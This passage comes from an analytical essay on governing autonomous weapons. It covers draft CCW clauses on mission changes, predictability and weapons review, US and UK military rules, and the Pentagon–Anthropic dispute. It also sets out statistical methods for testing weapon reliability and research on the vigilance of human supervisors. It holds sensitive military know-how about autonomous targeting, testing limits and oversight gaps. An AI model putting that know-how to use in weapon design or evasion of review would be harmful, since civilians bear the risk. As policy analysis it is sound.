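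"Intervention" is also weaker than approval, which requires someone with the authority to approve a change to consider it and agree before it takes effect. Intervention does require an act, so a chance to object would not satisfy the clause. If an aircraft notifies the operator that it will widen its search area in twenty seconds and the operator does nothing, nobody has intervened. But an operator who pressed "accept" without looking at a map would probably have intervened. The December clause did not specify who must act, what they must know, or whether they could act before launch.

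The table applies the December 2025 draft to the patrol.

| Event | Does the clause on mission parameters cover it? | Other relevant provisions in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft widens its own search area | Yes, if the change is significant | Limits on geographical scope |
| In-flight learning adds a radar signature | Yes, if the change is significant | Limits on types of target |
| The commander adds missile launchers | No, because a person made the change | Responsible chain of command; human assessment of legal obligations |
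| The operator adds an hour | No, for the same reason | Limits on duration; responsible chain of command |
| Engineers load software that accepts weaker matches | No, for the same reason | Review of modified weapons, if the effect on targeting is significant |
| Refugees walk into the box | No, because no parameter has changed | Users must be able to anticipate and control the effects |

So the clause would not establish a general duty to approve substantial changes. IHL still sets the binding rules for changes that people make. A commander who adds missile launchers without re-estimating civilian harm risks breaching Article 57, whether or not states adopt the Geneva text.

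### Türkiye's reading of the clause

A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated the country's understanding of paragraph 36(d), which is that a weapon may still navigate and protect itself within authorised parameters. The United Nations transcript shows the chair agreeing to put the statement on record.

This seems right for navigation. An aircraft that picks its own route around a thunderstorm, while staying inside the box, changes nothing the commander decided. Self-protection is a harder case. Suppose an anti-aircraft gun fires on the patrol and an aircraft attacks the gun. The order allowed attacks only on radar vehicles, so the aircraft has in effect added a target type. Türkiye could answer that the commander authorised self-protection beforehand. But the target list would then include an open category, roughly "whatever shoots at us", and nobody would have judged where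 those targets will be or who will be near them. That authorisation needs its own limits, such as a ban on firing back into a village.

Türkiye also stated that references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that "must" in the text reflects only obligations that each state already has. Türkiye's understandings do not bind the other delegations, but they make it harder to claim later that all states had agreed to a stronger reading.

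### No clause requires anyone to watch

The December draft did not expressly require anyone to monitor a weapon in flight. Its nearest equivalent was the recommendation that those responsible for a weapon's use be able to "adequately" anticipate and control its effects. Commanders could argue that a small area and a short time limit let them do this without a link to the weapon. The draft also recommended that users be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A patrol aircraft with a timer that ends its mission after two hours would meet the second option without an operator.

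That makes the limits more important, and at least one of them was in doubt. On 2 September, the observer group IHLYI asked the experts to keep the original wording that included the number of engagements, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, so the chair's suggested version had apparently dropped it. A general reference to the "scale" of an operation might cover the patrol's cap of four attacks, but a commander could also meet it by limiting the number of aircraft and leaving each one free to use all its munitions.

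Delegations did discuss how human supervisors can fail. The draft recommended measures against automation bias. The United States regarded this as fundamentally a personnel issue and wanted to move it to the provisions on accountability. Ukraine wanted to change "should" to "must". In a United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate argued that reducing bias is part of the precautions IHL already requires. This argument is sound to the extent that automation bias in supervisors causes foreseeable harm to civilians. It does not settle which measures a state has to take, and feasibility would limit those as it limits other precautions.

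### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The December draft had no clause requiring weapons to have these four qualities together. Clause 39(c) of the July 2026 draft required all four, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the return of the concepts. The ICRC linked the clause to the draft's prohibition on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. In its view, the two together put into practice the already binding ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

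In August the chair suggested a stricter version, by then numbered 40(c). He removed the word "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and extended predictability to cover the weapon's effects as well as its operation. The second change matters for the patrol, as the case of the radar beside the clinic showed.

In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Pakistan gave the fullest defence of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which it called "the load-bearing connection" between control and accountability. Its delegate argued that the paragraph on human control relies on people determining, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use will comply with IHL. People can anticipate those effects only if the weapon is predictable, and their determination is meaningful only if the weapon is reliable enough to behave consistently as expected. Other paragraphs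 call for individual accountability and effective investigations, which the delegate said depend on traceability and explainability after an attack.

The first half of this argument is persuasive, because a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot weigh them. The second half, about accountability, supports traceability more strongly than explainability. If a patrol aircraft hits a weather radar, investigators need to know which software the aircraft carried, what signal it received and how closely that signal matched the library. With those records they can establish who approved the threshold, even if nobody can explain why a neural network scored the signal as it did. An explanation would still be useful because it would help engineers prevent the next mistake, but that purpose is separate from accountability.

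Russia objected that it was unclear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant and how they would apply in practice. It offered to work on definitions but had difficulty accepting the terms without them. The United States argued that international humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and that any such provision needed a link to the rules on attack. Its counter-proposal recommended testing to "assess the reliability" of the weapon, including its functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but omitted predictability, traceability and explainability. This would preserve much of what a tester does but remove the recommendation that a weapon leave records.

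Türkiye objected to the omission of "adequately". Read literally, the clause demanded a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, and absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. France, Singapore and Australia also wanted a qualifier. The objection is fair, but "adequately" by itself lets each government decide what is adequate. In the United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate suggested that the weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. Under that standard, more uncertainty about which radar the aircraft will attack could be acceptable on a patrol over empty desert than on one over a town.

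The United Kingdom objected to the word "traceable" on narrower grounds. Engineers use it for the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origin of its data, and the logic behind its outputs. They do not generally use it for tracing an attack back to a responsible person, which is roughly what philosophers mean by the tracing condition. The British delegate therefore preferred to refer only to explainability. Defining both words would have been clearer than deleting one, since a system can have good records without good explanations.

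On 3 September the chair kept the clause and clarified what each concept required. The same revision less conspicuously weakened the December draft's recommendation that states ensure people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair said understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the new text states would ensure only that people *can* understand them, wording the United States had proposed the day before. An accurate manual could meet the new version even if the patrol's operator had never opened it. The draft dealt with training separately, which partly offsets this change.

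The four concepts thus survived until at least the day before adoption, and their paragraph was not among those the chair had reserved for private talks that evening. Switzerland and Belgium warned the negotiators meeting that night not to dilute the text further. None of this shows what wording was adopted. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

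### Reviewing a weapon after it changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states party to the protocol to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited this duty in March when it urged states to turn the draft's other recommendations on testing and review into law as well. However, the treaty refers to "new" weapons, and the patrol's aircraft may have passed their review three years ago and gone through eleven software versions since.

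A separate clause of the December draft recommended a review of any further development or modification with a "significant impact" on the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, or on the anticipated effects. Pakistan argued that such reviews matter more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind, and the update that makes the patrol accept weaker matches illustrates the reason.

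Russia and the United States both wanted to delete the clause, but for conflicting reasons. Russia considered it superfluous because legal review already covers later modifications. The United States insisted that reviews concern new weapons. If Russia is right, states party to the Protocol already have a binding duty to review important changes, and the clause would only have restated it. Ukraine wanted to keep the clause because new and modified weapons are different cases. It described weapons review as an emerging international standard and observed that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

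As an alternative to deletion, the United States proposed that states review a modification if it could make every use of the weapon unlawful, or if it could "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". This test depends on the modification's legal effect, whereas the December clause depended on its effect on the weapon's functions. An update that accepts weaker matches would probably trigger review under both. The American test is harder to apply in practice because someone has to do much of the legal analysis to find out whether a review is needed. A test based on functions is easier for engineers, who are usually the first to know that something has changed.

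The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep a threshold so that minor changes would not automatically trigger reviews. The United Kingdom proposed "material impact", arguing that lawyers who review weapons already work with materiality, and the chair used the term in his September draft. Some threshold is unavoidable, since no legal office can review every correction to a map display. But a threshold applied to each update separately will not catch gradual change. Ten updates might each lower the required match by one percentage point, and together they might make the weather radar count as a match. Reviewers would need to compare each version with the last one they approved, not just with the version before it.

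In the loose networks that Sari describes in his post for EJIL: Talk!, sensors and data processors could also fall under Article 36 if they count as parts of the weapon merely because they may contribute to an attack. It is not clear whether states intended this.

### The Review Conference and the next two years

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a "draft protocol" by 2028. A protocol is a treaty attached to the Convention and binds the states that join it. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that seven countries from several regions had wanted the draft a year earlier.

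Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The forum works by consensus, so this support was not enough to secure a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, likewise describes these two as reluctant while most states favoured a binding agreement.

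The conference agreed that the expert group would continue developing an instrument until 2028. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, the group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The states that could not agree on a treaty mandate in November will therefore argue about this again within the group.

Until then, the adopted elements are a record of what states were willing to accept as a basis for further work. Governments can copy them into their own military rules or quote them when criticising a particular weapon. Ignoring them does not in itself breach international law. If a "must" restates a duty that a state already has, a state that ignores it may be breaching that existing duty.

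### Time, area and retesting in the US directive

The United States resisted much of the Geneva wording, but its own Directive 3000.09 is more specific on several points. The January 2023 version requires testing to give the Defense Department sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with its commander's and operators' intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or seek additional operator input before continuing. The original 2012 version mentioned time but not area.

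For the patrol, this means that an aircraft chasing a radar truck towards the edge of the box must turn away or ask its operator. The Geneva clause would have stopped the aircraft from redrawing the edge, but it did not specify what should happen when the target crosses it. The directive's weakness is that it refers to engagements, and an aircraft may circle for two hours between them. It also does not require an operator to be available, so if the link is down, the aircraft can only end the engagement.

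"Additional operator input" has the same gap as "human intervention", since an operator can give input without much thought. The directive partly fills this gap by requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that US officials take this to mean broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Most of that involvement can happen before launch. The directive also requires interfaces that give operators feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, which suggests that someone is expected to check on the weapon at least sometimes.

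The directive is stricter about later changes than anything in the Geneva drafts. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the department must test and evaluate the system again to check that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. If a patrol aircraft learned a new signature in flight, the department would have to retest the aircraft, which in practice rules out unrestricted learning during a mission.

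Many autonomous weapons also need approval from very senior officials, once before formal development and again before deployment. A variant of an approved weapon can skip this step unless changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to fundamentally alter the use of autonomy. This is one of the few official attempts to list what makes a change substantial, and it is a good one. However, it applies to a class of weapon rather than to individual missions, so a commander who moves the operating area from desert to farmland would not refer the change to Washington as long as the weapon's approval covered both.

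The US Defense Department directive is an internal order that binds the department's personnel. It gives no rights to other states or to civilians in the area where a weapon operates. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the department can amend the directive without asking Congress.

### Continuing assurance in the British rules

The United Kingdom's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is an internal rulebook. The first part of this one contains directions that the ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow. JSP 936 covers military AI in general, from logistics software to weapons, and puts into practice ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022.

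The reliability principle comes closer than the Geneva drafts to requiring continued checks. AI systems must perform as expected within acceptable limits, and the ministry must regularly review and test those limits, particularly when systems learn over time or when forces deploy them in new contexts. Another principle requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

"Regularly" need not mean during a mission. A unit that retested its aircraft every six months could meet that standard and still have nobody watching when the navigation drifts. The reference to new contexts is more useful for the patrol, because it links retesting to changes in circumstances and not just to the calendar. If the commander moves the patrol box from open desert to a coast full of ships' radars, the software is the same but the old test results may no longer apply. The American rule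 on changes to the operating state would not require retesting in this case, since nothing in the aircraft has changed. The British rule would cover it, provided that somebody recognises the coast as a new context.

### When a supplier can change the software

Commercial companies now supply some of the AI models that armed forces use, and these companies may be able to alter a system after its users have approved it. This possibility was one issue in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

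One of Anthropic's reasons was technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The warning deserves some attention because it may reduce the company's sales. But it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and because it concerns general-purpose models, it is little evidence of how reliable a narrow program that compares radar signals with a library would be.

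On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California had earlier found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

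The government's concern that a supplier could alter a model applies to any autonomous weapon with software that an outsider can update, though this risk is not evidence that any supplier has altered a model in military use. People make such updates, so the Geneva clause on changes "by the system" would not cover them. The American duty to retest might apply, but only if the department knows about the update. Armed forces could require that only their own staff install new versions. They would then wait longer for corrections, including those for faults that make a weapon attack the wrong things, so they would also need a quick way to ground the weapon in the meantime.

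## What testing and field data can show about reliability

The value of a testing requirement depends on the evidence that tests can produce. The National Academies describe a traditional American sequence for aircraft in which developmental tests check the engineering, and operational tests then take place under conditions as close to combat as possible. A system that passes can enter use. The patrol's aircraft could pass both stages without a mistake and still attack the wrong vehicle in their first month of service.

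### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run 300 trials of the patrol. They count a trial as a failure if an aircraft attacks anything other than a radar vehicle, and they see no failures. Let *p* be the unknown probability of failure on one trial. If *p* is the same every time and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can then look for the value of *p* at which so good a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

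(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When a system has not failed in testing, statisticians can estimate the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials, a method called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, 200 missions would produce two failures on average, with an 87 percent chance of at least one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to doctors in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when surgeons were claiming to have done series of endoscopic operations without a death.

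The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor forecast of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions. A planner who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.33 percent after 300 trials without a failure. That is about two failures in 600 missions, while using the 1 percent bound as a forecast would give six. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

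The alternative is to start from what engineers already know and update it with each trial. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) developed Bayesian methods for doing this, which combine results from contractors' tests, developmental tests, live-fire tests and operational tests. These methods use more of the evidence, but the result depends on the starting estimate, so a manufacturer that starts with an optimistic one will need few flights to reach a high reliability figure. The same is true of cars, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list. Confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the engineers could justify beforehand.

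### Rare failures need enormous amounts of testing

In their classic paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

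*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock 2016), applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

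Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes such pessimism. He calculates from real traffic data for a few countries that the requirement falls to millions of test miles in most cases. The exception is Sweden, where he calculates a requirement of 1.9 billion miles, because fatal crashes there are already very rare and a safer standard of comparison requires a longer test.

Testing the patrol can still be useful despite these figures, because nobody expects a weapon to fail only once in a billion missions. Ashmore (2014), writing from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Testing can feasibly show a failure rate of 1 percent, but that may not be good enough, since fifty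 patrols a day would then produce a failure every second day on average. Showing a rate of 0.1 percent would take 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure would increase the number of trials needed.

### The bound belongs to the conditions of the test

As Butler and Finelli explain, software's faults are present from the start instead of developing through wear, and its failures seem random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. Testing software therefore means sampling the conditions it might encounter. Testers who fly 300 times over one desert range against the same three radars learn a great deal about how the software performs there, but very little about how it would perform elsewhere.

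Suppose the patrol fails on 0.5 percent of missions over desert and on 10 percent over a coast full of ships' radars. Testers who fly 95 percent of their trials over desert are measuring a combined rate of

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 1%.

A commander who then sends half the missions to the coast gets

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 5%.

The aircraft are identical, but the failure rate has risen fivefold. The testers could have noticed the danger by counting the coastal trials separately. Fifteen coastal trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate there of up to 18 percent, however many flights succeeded over the desert. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, applied the same requirement to the RAND figures, saying that the miles count only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally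 often.

Engineers can usually predict how a machine will perform in some conditions between those they tested. If an engine runs well at 10 and 30 degrees, they have good physical reasons to expect it to run at 20. USD(R&E), the US defense research office, says that machine learning has no theory to support such reasoning, and that small changes to a model's inputs often change its outputs chaotically. Scharre describes image classifiers that generally performed about as well as people but identified static-like patterns as animals with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

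An enemy, unlike weather or terrain, will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails most often and then create them. Hall (2017), an analyst on the US Joint Staff, writes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict performance against an adaptive adversary, and that machines lack the common sense a person would use to judge faulty data. If a cheap transmitter on a bus fools one aircraft, the enemy can buy a hundred more. The patrol's failure rate then moves towards the worst rate the enemy can find, and an average over the test range is little help in predicting it.

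Trials run before a software update tested a different program. A strict tester would therefore reset *n* to zero for every function that the update might affect, even when the update corrects a known fault, because the correction may introduce a new one. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli report, removing successive bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent, but engineers cannot assume that the next correction will help as much.

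The bound also assumes that *p* stays constant during a mission. This was untrue of the Patriot battery in 1991, whose timing error grew the longer it ran. Software that recognises unfamiliar conditions could warn the operator that the old figure no longer applies, if that software is reliable.

### Fifty aircraft can share one flaw

Eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and their computers shut down. According to Scharre, testing had not revealed the flaw, even though the date line's location was well known. The eight failures revealed a single fault, and a thousand hours of combined flight on the near side of the line would not have revealed it.

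Statisticians can put a number on this. If the results of any two aircraft have a correlation of *ρ*, then *m* aircraft give roughly as much information about the failure rate as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at zero, fifty aircraft are worth fifty. At 0.1 they are worth between eight and nine, and at 0.5 they are worth about two. For aircraft with the same software, flying on the same day against the same enemy, a high value is plausible for targeting errors and a low one for burst tyres.

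Giving each aircraft a different program would not solve the problem, because people find the same parts of a programming task hard and their programs tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have by chance. A second program that checks the first will therefore catch fewer errors than you would expect from its own test record.

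### A running test for the patrol

If trials before deployment cannot settle how reliable the system is, its missions can add evidence. Suppose the commander accepted the patrol expecting it to fail on 1 percent of missions, but fears that the true rate in the field is 5 percent. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised a test for such cases in the 1940s. It updates a score after every mission and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC) explains the method in a guide for engineers.

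The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the results so far at a 5 percent failure rate to their probability at a 1 percent rate. Each failure adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609, and each success adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041. It takes about 39 successes to offset one failure, because a failure is five times as likely at the 5 percent rate as at the 1 percent rate, while a success is almost equally likely at both.

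The commander also has to choose the chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 1 percent and the chance of clearing the patrol when the true rate is 5 percent. If both error rates are set at 5 percent, the alarm threshold is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, where the results are 19 times as probable under a true rate of 5 percent as under a true rate of 1 percent. The threshold for clearing the patrol is −2.944.

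| Failures so far | The test raises the alarm if they all fall within | The test clears the patrol if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | mission 72 |
| 1 | – | mission 112 |
| 2 | the first 8 missions | mission 152 |
| 3 | the first 48 missions | mission 192 |

A patrol that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 0.3 percent chance of failing twice in its first eight missions, which is why so few results can be enough for the test to reach a decision. But most bad weapons take longer to detect. At a true failure rate of 5 percent, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 64 missions before a decision. An exact calculation gives nearly 80, because it accounts for how far the last failure carries the score past the threshold. At one mission a day, the test would take two to three months, with three or four failures in that time, any of which may have killed somebody.

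This test is still efficient. The Census Bureau's *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* notes that Wald's method nearly minimises the average number of trials when either of the two suspected rates is the true one. Telford (1992), in *The Number of Tests Needed to Detect an Increase in the Proportion*, compared methods for detecting a decline in stored missiles. Detecting a rise from 15 to 40 percent defective took nine missiles with a fixed-size test and about five with a sequential one. Willard (1984) had already recommended a sequential test with a maximum length for annual missile trials.

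The commander can get a faster result by accepting more false alarms. Telford advises setting the two error rates according to the consequences of each mistake, and here a wrong attack is usually worse than a grounded aircraft. Accepting a 20 percent chance of a false alarm lowers the threshold to 1.558, so one failure on either of the first two missions is enough to raise the alarm. It also halves the approximate average number of missions needed when the true failure rate is 5 percent, to about 32.

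Wald's test is also slow to detect a weapon that starts well and then gets worse, perhaps because the enemy has invented a decoy. Sixty clean missions lower the score to −2.47, after which four failures in quick succession are needed to raise the alarm instead of two. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a remedy, which is to stop the score from falling below zero. However, the modified test never clears the weapon, and if it runs for long enough it will raise a false alarm about a good one.

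After a plainly wrong attack, commanders should not wait for the running test's score to reach its threshold. The score treats all failures alike, but engineers who examine a failure can often find its cause, and one failure is enough to prove that a particular software fault exists. The test is more useful for failures that look like bad luck, when each crew has an explanation for its own failures and nobody has counted them together.

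### Ways to gather evidence sooner

Near misses are more common than failures. The patrol's records might show an aircraft that began a dive at a weather radar and broke off, or a match that fell just below the threshold. If ten such events accompany every wrong attack, counting them produces evidence ten times as fast. Developers of driverless cars do something similar. Kalra and Paddock report that after a test driver takes over, the developers work out what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed.

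Estimating failures from near misses requires a steady ratio between the two, and a software update can change that ratio. If an update makes the software more confident in its mistakes, it will produce fewer low-confidence matches and more wrong attacks, so the near-miss record will improve even though the weapon has become less reliable. Image classifiers have, for example, identified animals in static with high confidence. Crews may also stop reporting near misses if their superiors use the reports against them.

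Trial runs without weapon release can test how aircraft select targets without the harm of a real attack. The aircraft search an area and record what they would have attacked, and people compare the list with what was there. Units could fly hundreds of these missions, over coasts as well as deserts, and repeat them after every update. However, these flights do not test the dive or the recall of an aircraft that has already committed to an attack. They also miss much of the enemy's behaviour, since an air-defence crew may save its decoys and some of its radar modes for a real war.

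The main benefit of pooling data from the whole fleet is speed. Fifty patrols flying daily would complete 64 missions within two days. But if one jammer causes three failures on the same afternoon, the score rises by 4.8 and the alarm sounds, even though all three failures have the same cause. That alarm may still be useful, but it doesn't prove that the failure rate is 5 percent everywhere. Pooling can also hide a local problem, which is more dangerous. If five of the fifty patrols fly over the coast and fail 20 percent of the time, while the other 45 fail 1 percent of the time, the pooled rate is 2.9 percent. That rate looks tolerable but hides the danger to people on the coast. Analysts should pool the data for speed and also keep separate scores for each region and software version.

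### Often nobody knows whether the target was right

All of this depends on being able to tell a success from a failure. Butler and Finelli observe that even in a laboratory, deciding whether a program's answer is correct can take much longer than running the program. On the patrol, a strike destroys much of the evidence and sometimes the aircraft too. If the radar signal stops after the strike, the radar may have been destroyed or its crew may have switched it off. The aircraft's log is unreliable evidence because it depends on the same library that identified the target. If that library misidentified a weather radar as a military one, the log would still record a correct hit.

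Missed failures distort the running test more than one might expect. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 percent, but investigators recognise only three failures in five and record the rest as successes. The apparent rate is then 3 percent, which lies between the two rates the test compares. By Wald's approximation, the chance of wrongly clearing the patrol rises from one in twenty to about one in three, and the average time to a decision nearly doubles. Under-reporting on this scale is realistic. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 percent of American road crashes go unreported, even though the country is at peace and has police and insurers to record them.

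Missions that find no target create a similar bias. A two-hour patrol over empty ground tests the weapon's engine and navigation, but not its ability to tell one radar from another. If only one mission in five meets a radar, it takes 320 flights to get 64 informative missions. A unit that counts all 320 as successes will be more confident in the weapon's ability to identify radars than those 64 missions justify.

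Armed forces could reduce the problem by choosing a random sample of attacks and investigating those thoroughly, using satellite images, intercepted messages and, where possible, people on the ground. The sample should be random because investigators otherwise tend to visit the sites that are easy to reach. Some sites will stay out of reach behind enemy lines, and investigators should record those results as "unknown". If there are more unknowns than the number of failures that would trigger an alarm, the commander should not act as though the weapon's reliability had been measured.

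### Recent work on testing after fielding

American guidance increasingly treats fielding as a stage of testing. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, published in September, recommends continuous testing, adversarial testing and run-time assurance. USD(R&E) says that systems designed to keep evolving make fixed test configurations "a thing of the past", and that assessment must continue after fielding. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, an American toolkit for responsible AI, recommends that users watch for drift, invalid inputs, changes in the operational context, and error or loss of skill among the people involved. The commander's approval of the patrol rests on assumptions about much the same things.

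*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that nobody can fully assure the operational reliability of autonomous weapons, so their users must keep validating it. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, and recommends that testers, operators and program offices keep revising the measures together. For instance, the commander could not work out from a signal-matching score of 99 percent on recorded data how often the patrol attacks the wrong vehicle. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, similarly insists that digital models need live data to stay realistic.

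*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed a dozen experts on topics including monitoring and re-accreditation in service. It covers command software rather than weapons, and its authors chose the experts from their own contacts. Its rule for what counts as a practice is still useful. A document had to make clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. An instruction to "watch for drift" would not meet that standard by itself, but a running test with stated failure rates and a threshold would.

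The pace of updates may be the hardest part of showing reliability. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, expects updates in "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He also thinks that without updates during a war, AI will become outdated and the enemy will corrupt it, so refusing updates would not solve the problem. If the patrol received new software every week, showing a failure rate below 1 percent for each version would take 43 failure-free trials a day, and testing would finish just as the next version arrived.

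## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

If new software arrives faster than testers can check it, more depends on the operator noticing when the patrol goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. Few of their experiments involved weapons, but several resemble parts of the operator's job, and one simulated a mission much like the patrol.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

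During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some of them watched for two hours without a break.

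*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* notes that the decline can begin within eight minutes when the task is especially demanding.

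An operator who watched the whole two-hour patrol alone could therefore be below their best for most of it. They may also do worse than the participants in Mackworth's clock test, because people generally detect fewer signals when signals are rarer. Those participants had 36 skips to find every hour, while an operator whose patrol fails on one mission in a hundred will watch for an average of 200 hours per failure. However, an aircraft diving at the wrong vehicle is much more conspicuous than a skipped step.

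Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. A telephone call after an hour, asking people to try harder, also improved their performance sharply, but warning them to expect more signals during a supposed danger period made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude from Mackworth's work that interruptions and feedback help, while urging people to be attentive does not. On that reading, the call worked because it was an interruption. They also describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and slow responses. A commander who tells an operator to watch closely is therefore probably not helping, but one who calls periodically may be.

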